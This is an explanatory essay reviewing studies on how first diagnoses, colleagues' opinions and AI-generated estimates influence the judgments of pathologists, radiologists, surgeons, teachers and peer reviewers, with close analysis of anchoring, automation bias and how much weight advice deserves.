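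The participants didn't know that the researchers had selected the first diagnoses for disagreement, so they had good reason to treat them as typical opinions from colleagues. The biopsies were also hard enough to justify some doubt about their own judgment. A pathologist who never deferred to a colleague on such biopsies would be overconfident. The trial shows that a first diagnosis influences the second, but it can't show that participants gave the first too much weight.

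### What the pathologists believed about themselves

Before the trial, the researchers asked participants how much a first diagnosis influenced them when they gave second opinions. According to The Hospitalist, 69 per cent said "somewhat" and 31 per cent "not at all". Healio's *Second opinions often influenced by first diagnosis* (2022) notes that nobody reported a great influence.

The pathologists who had said "not at all" were also swayed. Their relative risk for upward moves was 1.29, against 1.64 for the others, and the two groups hardly differed on downward moves. The upward difference was not statistically significant, but the confident group may really have been somewhat harder to sway. As a group they were wrong to claim complete immunity, though some individuals may have been right about themselves.

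The estate agents who denied following a listing price were describing a valuation they had just made, whereas these pathologists were describing their general practice. Pathologists rarely find out what they would have concluded without the first report, so a matching second opinion looks like confirmation even when a blind reading would have differed.

Most of the pathologists wanted to see the first diagnosis. Healio reports that 85 per cent did, while The Hospitalist reports that more than 60 per cent agreed or strongly agreed, so the higher figure may include those who agreed only slightly.

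First diagnoses may have a stronger influence in practice than in the trial. Elmore and colleagues point out that their participants were highly qualified and might have taken extra care because they knew they were in a study. Pathologists in practice may also feel social pressure to avoid offending a colleague, which participants reading slides for a study did not face. Greenfield, Pliskin and colleagues (2012) interviewed 35 Israeli specialists for *Orthopedic surgeons' and neurologists' attitudes towards second opinions*, and some called giving a second opinion on a colleague's patient within the same hospital a "collegial taboo".

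### First diagnoses that were not chosen to disagree

A second study from the same group, *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to ordinary practice. It compared three ways of diagnosing 100 biopsies, 20 from each class. One was a single blind reading. Another combined three blind readings of the same biopsy. The last also combined three readings, but the second reader saw the first diagnosis, and the third reader saw both earlier ones. These earlier diagnoses were the previous readers' actual conclusions, right or wrong. For each group of three readings, the researchers took the majority class, or the middle one if all three differed.

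Single readers were right 65.3 per cent of the time. Both kinds of group did better, by nearly the same amount.

| | Three blind readers | Earlier diagnoses visible |
|---|---|---|
| Combined diagnosis correct | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three chose the same class | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three agreed, among wrong combined diagnoses | 19.0% | 29.9% |
| Three different classes | 9.4% | 4.6% |

So showing real first diagnoses caused no visible loss of accuracy, as we would expect if harmful and helpful flips roughly cancel out. A small difference in either direction is still possible, because the confidence interval for the blind groups runs from 66.3 to 72.1 per cent. The blind readings also came from different pathologists, who had slightly less experience on average.

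Multiplying the rates in the table shows that three readers agreed on a wrong class for roughly 6 biopsies in 100 when they read blind, and 9 in 100 when they could see the earlier diagnoses. Of the unanimous diagnoses, about 12 per cent were wrong when the readers were blind and 15 per cent when they were not. A doctor who treats three matching diagnoses as strong confirmation would therefore be somewhat more likely to be misled if the readers had seen the earlier diagnoses.

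The expert panel had placed one biopsy in class V, but 7 of 16 groups with visible diagnoses put it in class III or lower, and two of those seven were unanimous for class III. Kerr and colleagues don't report how blind readers classified this biopsy, so the case can't show that seeing the diagnoses caused the lower classifications.

Third readers also felt more confident, by 0.56 points on a six-point scale, when they agreed with both earlier readers. Easy biopsies probably explain part of this, since they produce both agreement and confidence. But Kerr and colleagues worry that unanimity could give a reader misplaced confidence in a wrong diagnosis, and in these groups the earlier opinions partly caused the agreement.

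### Surgeons and neurologists choosing treatments

In *Do first opinions affect second opinions?*, Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues (2012) found no clear effect. They gave 172 orthopaedic surgeons and 160 neurologists in Israel questionnaires that each described eight hypothetical patients and possible treatments. Some physicians in each specialty learned what another physician had recommended, and the others did not. The researchers then scored how interventionist the chosen treatments were.

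Surgeons who knew that a colleague had suggested an intervention chose more interventionist treatments than those who did not know (odds ratio 1.44, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.12 to 1.85). Among neurologists the odds ratio was 1.09 (0.81 to 1.46), which is compatible with no effect. Clinical experience made no difference in either specialty.

An odds ratio of 1.44 is a smaller effect than a relative risk of 1.44. If half of the surgeons would have chosen the more interventionist treatment without a colleague's opinion, about 59 per cent would choose it with one. The effect was also uneven. It was significant in four of the eight scenarios, and only two of those would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests.

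The evidence that surgeons are easier to sway than neurologists is weak. One result was significant and the other was not, but a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.16 for the difference between them. The scenarios may also be responsible for the difference. *Are Second-Opinions Objective?* (Vashitz, Davidovitch and Pliskin, 2010), an earlier conference abstract, refers to a separate orthopaedic questionnaire, so the surgeons and neurologists answered different questions. If the surgeons' choices included an operation and the neurologists' choices were more alike, a colleague's opinion had more room to show an effect on the surgeons.

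The abstract also reports that the surgeons became more conservative when the patient planned to see another physician afterwards. This can't be anchoring, because nobody had proposed anything yet. Some of the response to a first opinion may therefore come from knowing that another physician is involved, rather than from what that physician recommends. Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *Second Opinions May Be Influenced by the First Doctor's Opinion* (2011) says that some participants learned only that an earlier recommendation existed, which could have helped to separate the effect of another physician's involvement from the effect of the recommendation. The abstract describes a stronger shift when surgeons knew the recommendation itself.

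Several differences could explain why Elmore and colleagues found a more consistent effect. They had thousands of readings and could compare each participant's reading with that person's own blind reading of the same biopsy. Vashitz and colleagues compared different physicians, who may differ in how readily they operate. The tasks also differed. A written scenario gives everyone the relevant facts, but a pathologist has to find them on the slide, and a colleague's diagnosis may influence where the pathologist looks and which cells seem abnormal. Neither study tested that explanation.

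The scenarios had no clearly best treatment, so the surgeons could not be swayed from a correct answer. A surgeon who follows a colleague when two treatments are equally good does the patient no obvious harm and may spare them some confusion. But a patient who asked for an independent opinion gets one that is less independent than it appears.

### Whether to hide the first diagnosis

In UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?*, Elmore concludes that physicians who give second opinions should not see the first if the goal is an independent diagnosis. The survey results strengthen the case, because pathologists can't correct for a first diagnosis's influence if they don't notice it. Letting each pathologist decide when to look would rely on their ability to notice that influence, which the trial calls into question.

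Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, accepts that pathologists are mostly unaware of this bias but objects to a general rule. Guo told The Hospitalist that the first report sometimes contains critical information that the second pathologist needs, so the decision should depend on the individual case. Kerr and colleagues similarly point out that a blind reader can't take earlier readers' observations into account.

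That objection concerns the contents of a full report, but participants in the trial saw only a diagnosis. A laboratory could pass on the patient's history and test results while holding back the first pathologist's conclusion. This would be harder where the report mixes findings with interpretation, as with "severe atypia", which describes the cells but also nearly determines the diagnostic class.

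Elmore proposes that the second pathologist examine the specimen without the first report "at least initially". Kerr and colleagues likewise suggest a blind review, followed by a discussion if the two diagnoses differ. Most of their participants said they already look at the slides before reading the first opinion, but they read it before settling on their own diagnosis, so an early impression can change without being recorded. Recording a diagnosis before reading the first opinion would preserve any disagreement, although it might not stop the pathologist from giving way later.

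Blinding would also create more work. Readers disagreed in about 50 of every 100 three-reader groups when blinded, compared with 40 when they could see the earlier diagnoses. Someone would have to resolve the ten extra disagreements, and neither study tested whether discussion resolves them correctly. A senior pathologist might just persuade a junior one. Blinding may not be worth the extra work on easy biopsies, but a laboratory can't always tell in advance which ones are easy, and the first pathologist may be confident but wrong.

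Vishal Patel, a skin cancer specialist at George Washington University, told The Hospitalist that artificial intelligence might make pathologists' readings more consistent. But a program's estimate would also be a proposed answer, like a colleague's first diagnosis.

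## Experts shown an AI's estimate

In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts judged 20 patches of tissue twice, the second time with an AI's estimate on the screen. In their second judgments, they gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own first estimate. Most of the experts were pathologists with more than 15 years' experience.

The AI was a working cell-detection program, so its mistakes were real. The researchers had trained it on only one of the three image collections that supplied the patches. Its estimates were very accurate on about half of the patches and substantially too high or too low on the rest. The screen also showed which cells the program had detected, so participants could check its estimate against the tissue.

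### The weight of the AI's number

Rearranging the formula for weight of advice makes the final estimate a weighted average of the first estimate and the advice. Rosbach and colleagues fitted an equation of this form to all 560 AI-assisted estimates:

final estimate = constant + b₁ × first estimate + b₂ × AI's estimate + participant's offset + error.

Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model because it combines weights that are the same for everyone with an offset that differs between participants. The offset keeps someone who habitually guesses high from distorting the weights. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. If a pathologist gave two patches the same first estimate, but the AI's number was 10 points higher for one of them, the pathologist's final estimate for that one was about 4.4 points higher on average.

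The 0.44 figure probably overstates the AI's influence. The program examined the same tissue as the pathologist, so its estimate would help to predict the pathologist's second estimate even if the pathologist never saw it. Suppose the true share is 50 per cent and the pathologist first says 30. A second look without the AI would probably give a number closer to 50, and the AI's estimate would probably be closer to 50 too. In the extreme case, where the pathologist's errors on the two occasions are unrelated and as large as the AI's, the equation would give the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's estimate weights close to one half each, even if the AI had no influence.

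People tend to repeat their own errors, so the real distortion is probably smaller. The experiment didn't include a second unaided reading, which would have shown how much smaller. The dermatopathology trial did, so it could separate a colleague's influence from ordinary changes of mind.

### Smaller errors, but not more correct classifications

With the AI's help, the average distance from the true percentage fell from about 14.4 points to 12.0. Some of this gain may come from practice, because the AI-assisted reading always came second.

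In 67 of the 560 readings, participants moved their estimate across the threshold of 25 per cent tumour cells to the same side as the AI's. The move corrected the classification in 29 readings and made it wrong in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report those 38, 7 per cent of all readings, as automation bias. So although the typical error shrank, following the AI across the threshold introduced nine more wrong classifications than it corrected.

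The two results are compatible, because a shift changes a classification only if it crosses the threshold, whatever its size. An excess of nine could also easily be due to chance, and some estimates near 25 per cent would have crossed the threshold on a second look even without an AI.

### Collins's objection

Collins argues that following advice that is usually good is not anchoring bias, even when the advice turns out to be wrong. Collins is criticising an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that an AI model was 85 per cent accurate and picked practice examples that matched that figure. They then reversed eight of its 36 predictions in the main task, which reduced its accuracy to 58 per cent. Workers who followed the reversed predictions were acting on what the researchers had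 told them.

In a second experiment by the same researchers, workers with AI help did worse than unaided workers when the AI was wrong, and better when it was right. Collins points out that every change to the procedure that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Collins thinks people more often move too little towards an AI's answer than too much.

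This objection is a good one against Rosbach and colleagues' use of the word "anchoring". The AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the pathologist's first estimate in 297 readings and further away in 234. An estimate that accurate should get about half the weight, so a weight of 0.44 is not excessive.

They reply that participants moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was poor. Its weight was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. But nobody told the participants which estimates were poor, and a less accurate estimate can still help if the truth lies between the two. Suppose the truth is 30, the first estimate is 20 and the AI's estimate is 45. Moving 30 per cent of the way to the AI's estimate gives 27.5, which is much closer to the truth than 20.

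The fall from 0.74 to 0.30 suggests that the experts recognised some of the bad advice, but part of the fall would probably appear even if they hadn't. The AI tends to be closer to the truth than the pathologist when the pathologist's first estimate was unusually bad. A pathologist who looks at such a patch again is likely to move towards the truth, and so towards the AI's estimate.

### Ten seconds per patch

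Participants judged half of the patches in each round under a ten-second countdown. With the countdown, the weight they gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight they gave their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Harmful flips occurred in 19 of 280 readings in each condition.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, because the average error in the harmful flips was 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. But with 19 readings in each group and a wide spread, that difference is only about 1.35 times its standard error, so it could well be due to chance.

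Relying more on the AI under time pressure may also be sensible. Participants working alone had an average error of 13.6 points without time pressure and 15.3 with it. If the best weight to give the AI's estimate was 0.5 without time pressure, this loss of accuracy would raise it to about 0.56, assuming independent errors. That increase of 0.06 is close to the observed increase of 0.07. With the AI's help, the average error was 11.7 points without time pressure and 12.2 with it, so the AI may have offset some of the accuracy lost to time pressure, although the experiment was too small to confirm this.

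Rastogi and colleagues also found that workers given 25 seconds rejected more of the reversed predictions than workers given 10, but Collins notes that the result was barely significant. In the general-knowledge studies by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, time pressure made no difference to anchoring. The pathologists may have relied on the AI because they knew their own hurried estimates were worse, rather than because they had no time to adjust away from its estimate.

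### Experience

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it, reliance averaged about 0.5. It fell by 0.06 with each step up through four levels of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. The study provides little evidence about beginners, because only two participants had less than five years' experience. Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced pathologists may underuse good advice.

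Participants who were confident in their unaided estimate relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were confident in their AI-assisted estimate had relied on it more. The second result could mean that confidence in the AI encourages reliance on it, or that people feel more certain when the AI agrees with them.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) compared the effects of correct and incorrect advice. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that the researchers attributed to an AI. The first ten suggested grades were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

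| Radiologists | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far more often than less experienced ones did, and were no worse at accepting right ones. This is an exception to the trade-off that Collins describes. Unlike a general reluctance to follow advice, better knowledge of mammograms lets a reader tell good advice from bad.

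Even so, the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. Like the ChatGPT trial in Pakistan, the study had no comparison group without suggestions, so it's unclear how many of these errors the suggestions caused. Collins's complaint about misleading practice examples also applies, since ten correct grades in a row gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system.

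### The same wrong score from a colleague or an AI

The results of an experiment on teachers are harder to explain as sensible trust, because the teachers had everything they needed to work out the answer. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work scored 5 out of 10. They told some that the score came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grading system.

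The score of 5 was too harsh in one version, where four of the five answers were correct and the fair score was 8, and too generous in the other, where only one was correct and the fair score was 2. A list beside the work marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The teachers then gave their own scores.

When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave scores that were on average 1.4 points from the fair score, compared with 1.6 points for teachers who thought it came from an AI. The difference is 0.20 points, or about 14 per cent. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues put it at 0.30 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22 per cent.

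When the 5 was too generous, the average gap was 1.9 points with a colleague's score and 1.8 with an AI's. That difference was not significant, but its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores.

Because the answers were already marked, the source of the score should have made no difference. The effect of the AI label is good evidence of an error, though a small one. This effect doesn't show how much seeing the 5 changed the teachers' scores, because every teacher saw it. Some might not have given exactly 8 or 2 even without it. In comments at the end, several wrote that they consider a student's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when grading.

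Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let a harsh AI's score stand because they saw the AI as competent. This explanation is doubtful because, on average, teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions. They also gave these ratings after choosing a score, so they may have been partly justifying a decision they had already made.

The label had a statistically significant effect on harsh scores among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but not among the others. Some of the groups' confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that such teachers are easier to sway. Still, the result gives an organisation little reason to assume that its most technically confident staff will be the best at catching an AI's mistakes.

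### The effort of objecting

Reviewers may also accept a proposed answer because rejecting it takes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this on 2,784 online workers, who were not experts. The workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the statement was correct.

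Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type the right one. Those who had to type the right figure made fewer corrections and missed more of the AI's errors, but they rejected fewer figures that were right. They were correct in 68 per cent of their judgments, against 66 per cent for the others, but this difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model.

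Participants may have accepted figures they doubted to avoid typing a replacement. But looking for a replacement is also a useful check, because someone who suspects that 533 is wrong and then finds it in the right cell of the table will withdraw the objection. Laziness would better explain the missed errors, and extra checking would explain the drop in mistaken objections. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could judge the figures and another correct them. This would remove the incentive to accept a doubtful figure but might also lose the benefit of the check.

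Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI less favourably missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but they rejected more correct figures.

The sceptics' advantage may depend on how often the AI was wrong. Beck and colleagues measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures. Rejecting every figure would have scored 57 per cent, and accepting every figure 43. If the AI had been wrong on one table in 20, the sceptics' extra objections might have lowered their scores overall. So the experiment doesn't show that sceptics are better reviewers in general.

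Some participants first saw three correct figures from the AI and others saw three wrong ones, but both groups treated the later figures alike. This counts somewhat against the view that reviewers weigh an AI's advice by its past accuracy. However, participants may not have noticed that the early figures were wrong, since they would have had to catch the errors themselves.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference either. The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82 per cent of figures with a misspelled number but only 31 per cent of those that broke the rules for what to count, so effort and incentives can't do much to help reviewers who don't understand why an answer is wrong.

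### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

The best evidence for Collins's view that people underuse good advice comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. Sometimes they also saw an AI's probabilities, sometimes the patient's clinical history, and sometimes both. The study used the pooled opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

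Unlike the workers in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, these radiologists received honest information about the AI. Before they began, they read about its performance and saw 50 examples of its output. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them. When they saw its probabilities, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

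One group of radiologists read every case in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. Their answers moved towards the AI's probabilities when these were displayed, but probabilities shown in an earlier session had no visible effect. This design avoids the main weakness of the pathology experiment, where the aided reading always came last.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with Bayes' rule. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. After taking logarithms, a reader who follows the rule just adds the AI's evidence to their own view. The researchers let both parts have weights:

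log odds of final answer = b × AI's evidence + d × log odds of own answer.

Both weights are 1 for a reader who updates correctly. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate b at 0.26 and d at 0.87. The doctor in the earlier example, who thought a diagnosis 40 per cent likely before a colleague named it, should have raised that estimate to 73 per cent. With the radiologists' estimated weights and without the equation's constant, the doctor would raise it only to 50 per cent.

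The radiologists' b of 0.26 isn't comparable with the pathologists' 0.44. The pathologists' weight is the AI's share of their final estimate, which should be one half if the AI is as good as they are. The radiologists' weight is the fraction of the AI's evidence that they used, which should be 1.

These radiologists became less accurate when the AI was uncertain. Giving the AI's estimate too little weight cannot fully explain this, because a reader who moves in the right direction but not far enough should still gain from the AI. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the drop to a second error. They argue that the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

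Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have a disease, and a radiologist who sees a shadow on an X-ray puts the probability at 50 per cent. An AI then gives an estimate of 30 per cent based on the same shadow. The radiologist should probably go lower, because the AI's estimate from the same evidence is lower than their own. But they may go higher if they treat the 30 per cent as new evidence for the disease, since it is three times the usual rate.

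The data fit this account. When the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60 per cent, the radiologists' own probabilities rose on average, although correct updating would have lowered them. The researchers calculated that ignoring the overlap would move a radiologist in the wrong direction in about a fifth of all assessments, and in these the AI made radiologists less accurate. In about a quarter of assessments, the AI's evidence was strong enough to help even a radiologist who ignored the overlap, and accuracy improved considerably. Over all assessments, the gains and losses cancelled out.

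Urging the radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore be risky, because it would also increase their moves in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its answer. If radiologists could learn to combine the AI's answer correctly with their own judgment, showing it to them would be worthwhile in many more cases.

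## Estimating before or after hearing advice

People might combine a proposed answer with their own judgment better if they formed that judgment first. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared estimating before and after seeing advice in five studies. Some participants estimated first and could revise after seeing the advice (the assess-first order), while others saw the advice before estimating (the disclosure-first order).

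The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes an online study in which 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph. They could earn a small bonus for a guess within three years of the true age. Half saw advice on the age before seeing the photograph. The researchers said that the advice was another participant's answer, but it was the median guess of a separate group. Rader and colleagues call a median like this *representative* advice, since roughly half of the people who judge the photograph alone would guess higher and half lower.

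In all five studies, fewer estimates ended up close to the advice among people who saw it first than in the assess-first group. Most research on anchoring would lead us to expect the opposite. Rader and colleagues call this result the *push-away effect*.

### Why people moved away from representative advice

The proposed explanation is that the order changes how much people trust the advice. Suppose the advice is 40. Someone who has already guessed 41 takes the agreement as a sign that both numbers are about right, and settles on or near 40. Someone who guessed 55 doubts the advice and mostly ignores it. Because the advice was a median, many people's first guesses were probably close to it.

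Someone who hears 40 before seeing the photograph has no guess of their own for it to match. They start from 40, look for signs that the person is older or younger, and finish a little above or below. Participants who heard the advice first were less confident in it, and a statistical analysis in the second study linked this lower confidence to their adjusting away from the advice. In the third study, they were also more likely to judge the advice unfavourably and to look for more cues. We would want a reviewer to treat a doubtful proposal this way, but here the advice was usually more accurate than one person's guess from the photograph.

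"Push-away" means that people who hear the advice first end up further from it than people who assess first, even if both groups move towards it. For example, someone who would have guessed 50 alone, and who says 43 after hearing 40, has moved a long way towards the advice. They still count as pushing away if an assess-first participant with the same opinion would have ended at 40.

The push-away effect is also easy to miss. Some people give final estimates above the advice and others below it, so the group's median hardly changes, and the anchoring index compares only medians. To detect the effect, researchers have to look at how the estimates spread around the advice. Classic anchoring experiments use high and low anchors, where the effect would be hard to notice. When Rader and colleagues used a median as the anchor in a classic procedure, they found the effect there too.

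### Which order was more accurate

Another experiment, with 1,232 people, varied the quality of the advice. Some participants received extreme age guesses from another group, such as 20 or 60 for a man of 40. Those who saw such advice before guessing stayed near it even when it was improbable, which made them less accurate. Those who had already guessed were better at ignoring it.

The assess-first group was also more accurate with good advice, because the disclosure-first group moved away from it. The disclosure-first group therefore did worse with both kinds of advice, for opposite reasons. But both groups were more accurate than people who received no advice, so hearing advice before estimating is better than not hearing it, at least when guessing ages.

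An earlier paper, Koehler and Beauregard's (2006) *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, found that people trusted advice more when they saw it before making their own estimates. Forty students estimated the years of 100 historical events, such as the founding of the Hudson's Bay Company. Each student's answers went to two others, one who saw them before estimating and one who saw them after. Everyone then judged how likely the true year was to fall within a set interval around the first student's estimate.

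By that point both students had the same information, so the order should not have affected their confidence. But across three experiments, people who had seen the advice first were more confident in it. In the third, participants also gave an estimate that was supposed to leave the advice out. Koehler and Beauregard conclude that the advice had pulled these estimates towards it. People then took the agreement between their estimates and the advice as support for the advice, although the advice had partly caused it.

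The two papers may disagree because their participants received different kinds of advice. Koehler and Beauregard passed on individual students' guesses, many of which were probably far from what another student would have guessed. A student who had already guessed would distrust such a number, while one who saw it first would move towards it and find it more plausible. The median that Rader and colleagues gave was close to many people's first guesses, so guessing first made it more credible. If this is right, seeing advice first makes people trust unusual advice too much and typical advice too little.

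### Egocentric discounting

A drawback of judging first is that people then tend to favour their own answer, which is called egocentric discounting. Himmelstein and Budescu's range of 0.2 to 0.3 for the typical weight of advice comes from experiments in which people estimated first. In a later and larger analysis, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined 129 datasets on 17,296 people and found a higher mean weight of 0.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). They also found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the literature, so the true average may be lower.

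Participants gave advice more weight when the experimenters described the adviser more favorably. The weight was 0.32 when the description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice.

Bailey and colleagues treat 0.5 as the rational weight. The best weight depends on how accurate the two people are, and also on how far their errors overlap. For someone whose errors have a standard deviation of s, and an adviser whose errors have a standard deviation of t and a correlation of r with that person's, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

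best weight of advice = (s² − r·s·t) / (s² + t² − 2r·s·t),

assuming that neither tends to be too high or too low. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight stays at one half even when their errors partly overlap. In most of these experiments the adviser is another participant, so equal accuracy is a fair assumption on average.

Overlap matters more when the adviser is worse. If the adviser's errors are typically twice as large as the judge's, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors lowers the best weight on the advice from 0.2 to zero. An expert may therefore be right to give a novice's answer little weight, especially if both rely on the same evidence. Even between equals, a correlation of 0.5 means that averaging removes only a quarter of the error variance instead of half.

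If a person's own estimate and the advice are equally accurate and have independent errors, giving the advice a weight of 0.3 reduces the variance from 1 to 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Equal weighting would reduce it to 0.5, so a weight of 0.3 achieves 84 per cent of the possible reduction. But this holds only if everyone moves three tenths of the way towards the advice. If 0.3 is an average across some people who copy the advice and others who ignore it, the variance stays at 1, unless people are good at telling which of the two answers is better.

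The weight people give to advice also depends on how far it is from their first estimate. In one set of data that Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed, people estimated the distances between European capitals. They gave less weight to advice that was very close to their first estimate or very far from it. Ignoring close advice does little harm, because it would hardly have changed the answer. Ignoring distant advice is sensible if the adviser has blundered, but people who do so may learn least when their own answer is badly wrong.

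### Does the first answer become an anchor?

Having people estimate before they hear advice would replace one anchor with another if recording an answer makes them stay close to it. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) provides some evidence on this. In the study, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods. One group gave a first estimate, then saw five other people's estimates and could revise. They kept their first answer 52.5 per cent of the time. Their average error fell from 91 to 76 calories, but averaging their first estimate with the other five would have reduced it to 55.

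The other group saw six people's estimates without learning what the food was. This group's average error was only 66 calories. Because its members had only the estimates to use, they weighted them more evenly than the first group did, but they were less confident in their answers.

None of the 89 participants in a second study recorded a first estimate. People who knew the food saw its name and six estimates together, and their average error was 76 calories, the same as in the first study. This compares different groups across two studies, but it suggests that recording an estimate first adds little error beyond what comes from already having an opinion.

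Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel argue that this counts against anchoring as the explanation, since the second study gave people no explicit first number. They think people favour their own answer because they know the reasons for it but not the reasons for other people's. But they also think people form estimates without being asked, and an unrecorded estimate could still be an anchor. The studies are better evidence of the effect of recording an answer than of why people prefer their own.

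Rader and colleagues recommend judging before hearing advice, but their third study found an exception. Some participants saw five estimates of the calories in an unnamed food, gave an answer, then learned the food's name and could revise. They changed their answer about 80 per cent of the time, yet their average error was 66 calories, compared with 78 for people who saw the name and the estimates together. Seeing the estimates first worked well, perhaps because five independent estimates are a much better starting point than one. Someone reviewing a single proposal lacks that advantage, and a reviewer can't judge a case without knowing what it is.

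### Peer reviewers who revised their scores

Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*. At many computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and may then change the score, but few do. At one large conference in 2016, only 9.8 per cent of reviews changed in score. The reviewers may have been anchored on their first scores, but the replies may also have been weak.

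To tell these apart, the researchers needed a reply that clearly improved the paper and a control group that had the reply's information from the start. They wrote a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated graph. The 54 reviewers in the control group saw the animation, in which a rating rose from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. Another 54 saw it frozen on the first frame, where the rating rose only to 2.23.

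Participants thought the study was about new media in papers, and the review form asked for comments on animated figures. When reviewers in the second group said they had seen none, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault and asked them to reload the page. The animation then worked, and they could revise their scores. Because the paper's authors hadn't caused the fault, reviewers had no reason to hold it against the paper. Without anchoring, their final scores should have matched the control group's on average.

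| Average score | First | Revised | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The evaluation score, which rates how well the evidence supports the paper's conclusions, rose to the control group's level, and the overall score rose three quarters of the way to it. Liu and colleagues measured the remaining difference as the chance that a random control score would be higher than a random revised score, with ties split evenly. This chance would be 50 per cent if there were no anchoring. It was 50 per cent for the overall score (95 per cent confidence interval 40 to 61) and 49 per cent for the evaluation score (38 to 59), so they found no significant evidence of anchoring.

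This does not rule out anchoring. Before the revision, the chance that a control score would be higher was only 59 per cent for the overall score, so any anchoring would have been hard to detect. The interval after the revision extends to 61 per cent, so the gap may not have shrunk at all. The evaluation score is more informative, because the chance started at 64 per cent and the later interval stops at 59. Reviewers probably closed at least part of that gap, but they could still have been considerably anchored.

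The trial also shows that unchanged scores are weak evidence of anchoring. Of the 54 reviewers who saw the correction, 39 kept their overall score and 28 changed no score at all. But judging by the control group's scores, the better result should have raised the average overall score by only about half a point. Seven more one-point increases would have brought the revised average level with the control group's.

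Some participants said they didn't know whether even the better result was impressive, which may explain why it had so little effect. Most were doctoral students, and they all reviewed the same short paper. They revised their scores within a half-hour session and did not have to defend them to colleagues. In an exploratory comparison, reviewers with little confidence in their judgment ended about half a point below similar control reviewers, while confident reviewers ended with exactly the same score as confident control reviewers. Each group had only 13 unconfident reviewers, so the half-point difference could easily be due to chance.

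More importantly for reviewing proposals, these reviewers learned that they had been looking at a broken graph, which removed the basis for their first score. Another person's opinion doesn't remove that basis, so someone could readily correct a score after a technical fault and still discount a colleague's disagreement. But opinions can change scores too. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 47 per cent of reviewers changed their scores after seeing those of other, fictitious reviewers.

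### People who reveal their own answer when asking for advice

People who form an opinion before asking for advice can influence the adviser by revealing it. Someone who wants to know how long a project will take can just ask, or can add "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?", an example from the journal newsletter OBHDP (2024). With the added question, the adviser hears an estimate before making one, which is a disclosure-first order. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people asking for numerical advice included an anchor like this 20 to 50 per cent of the time.

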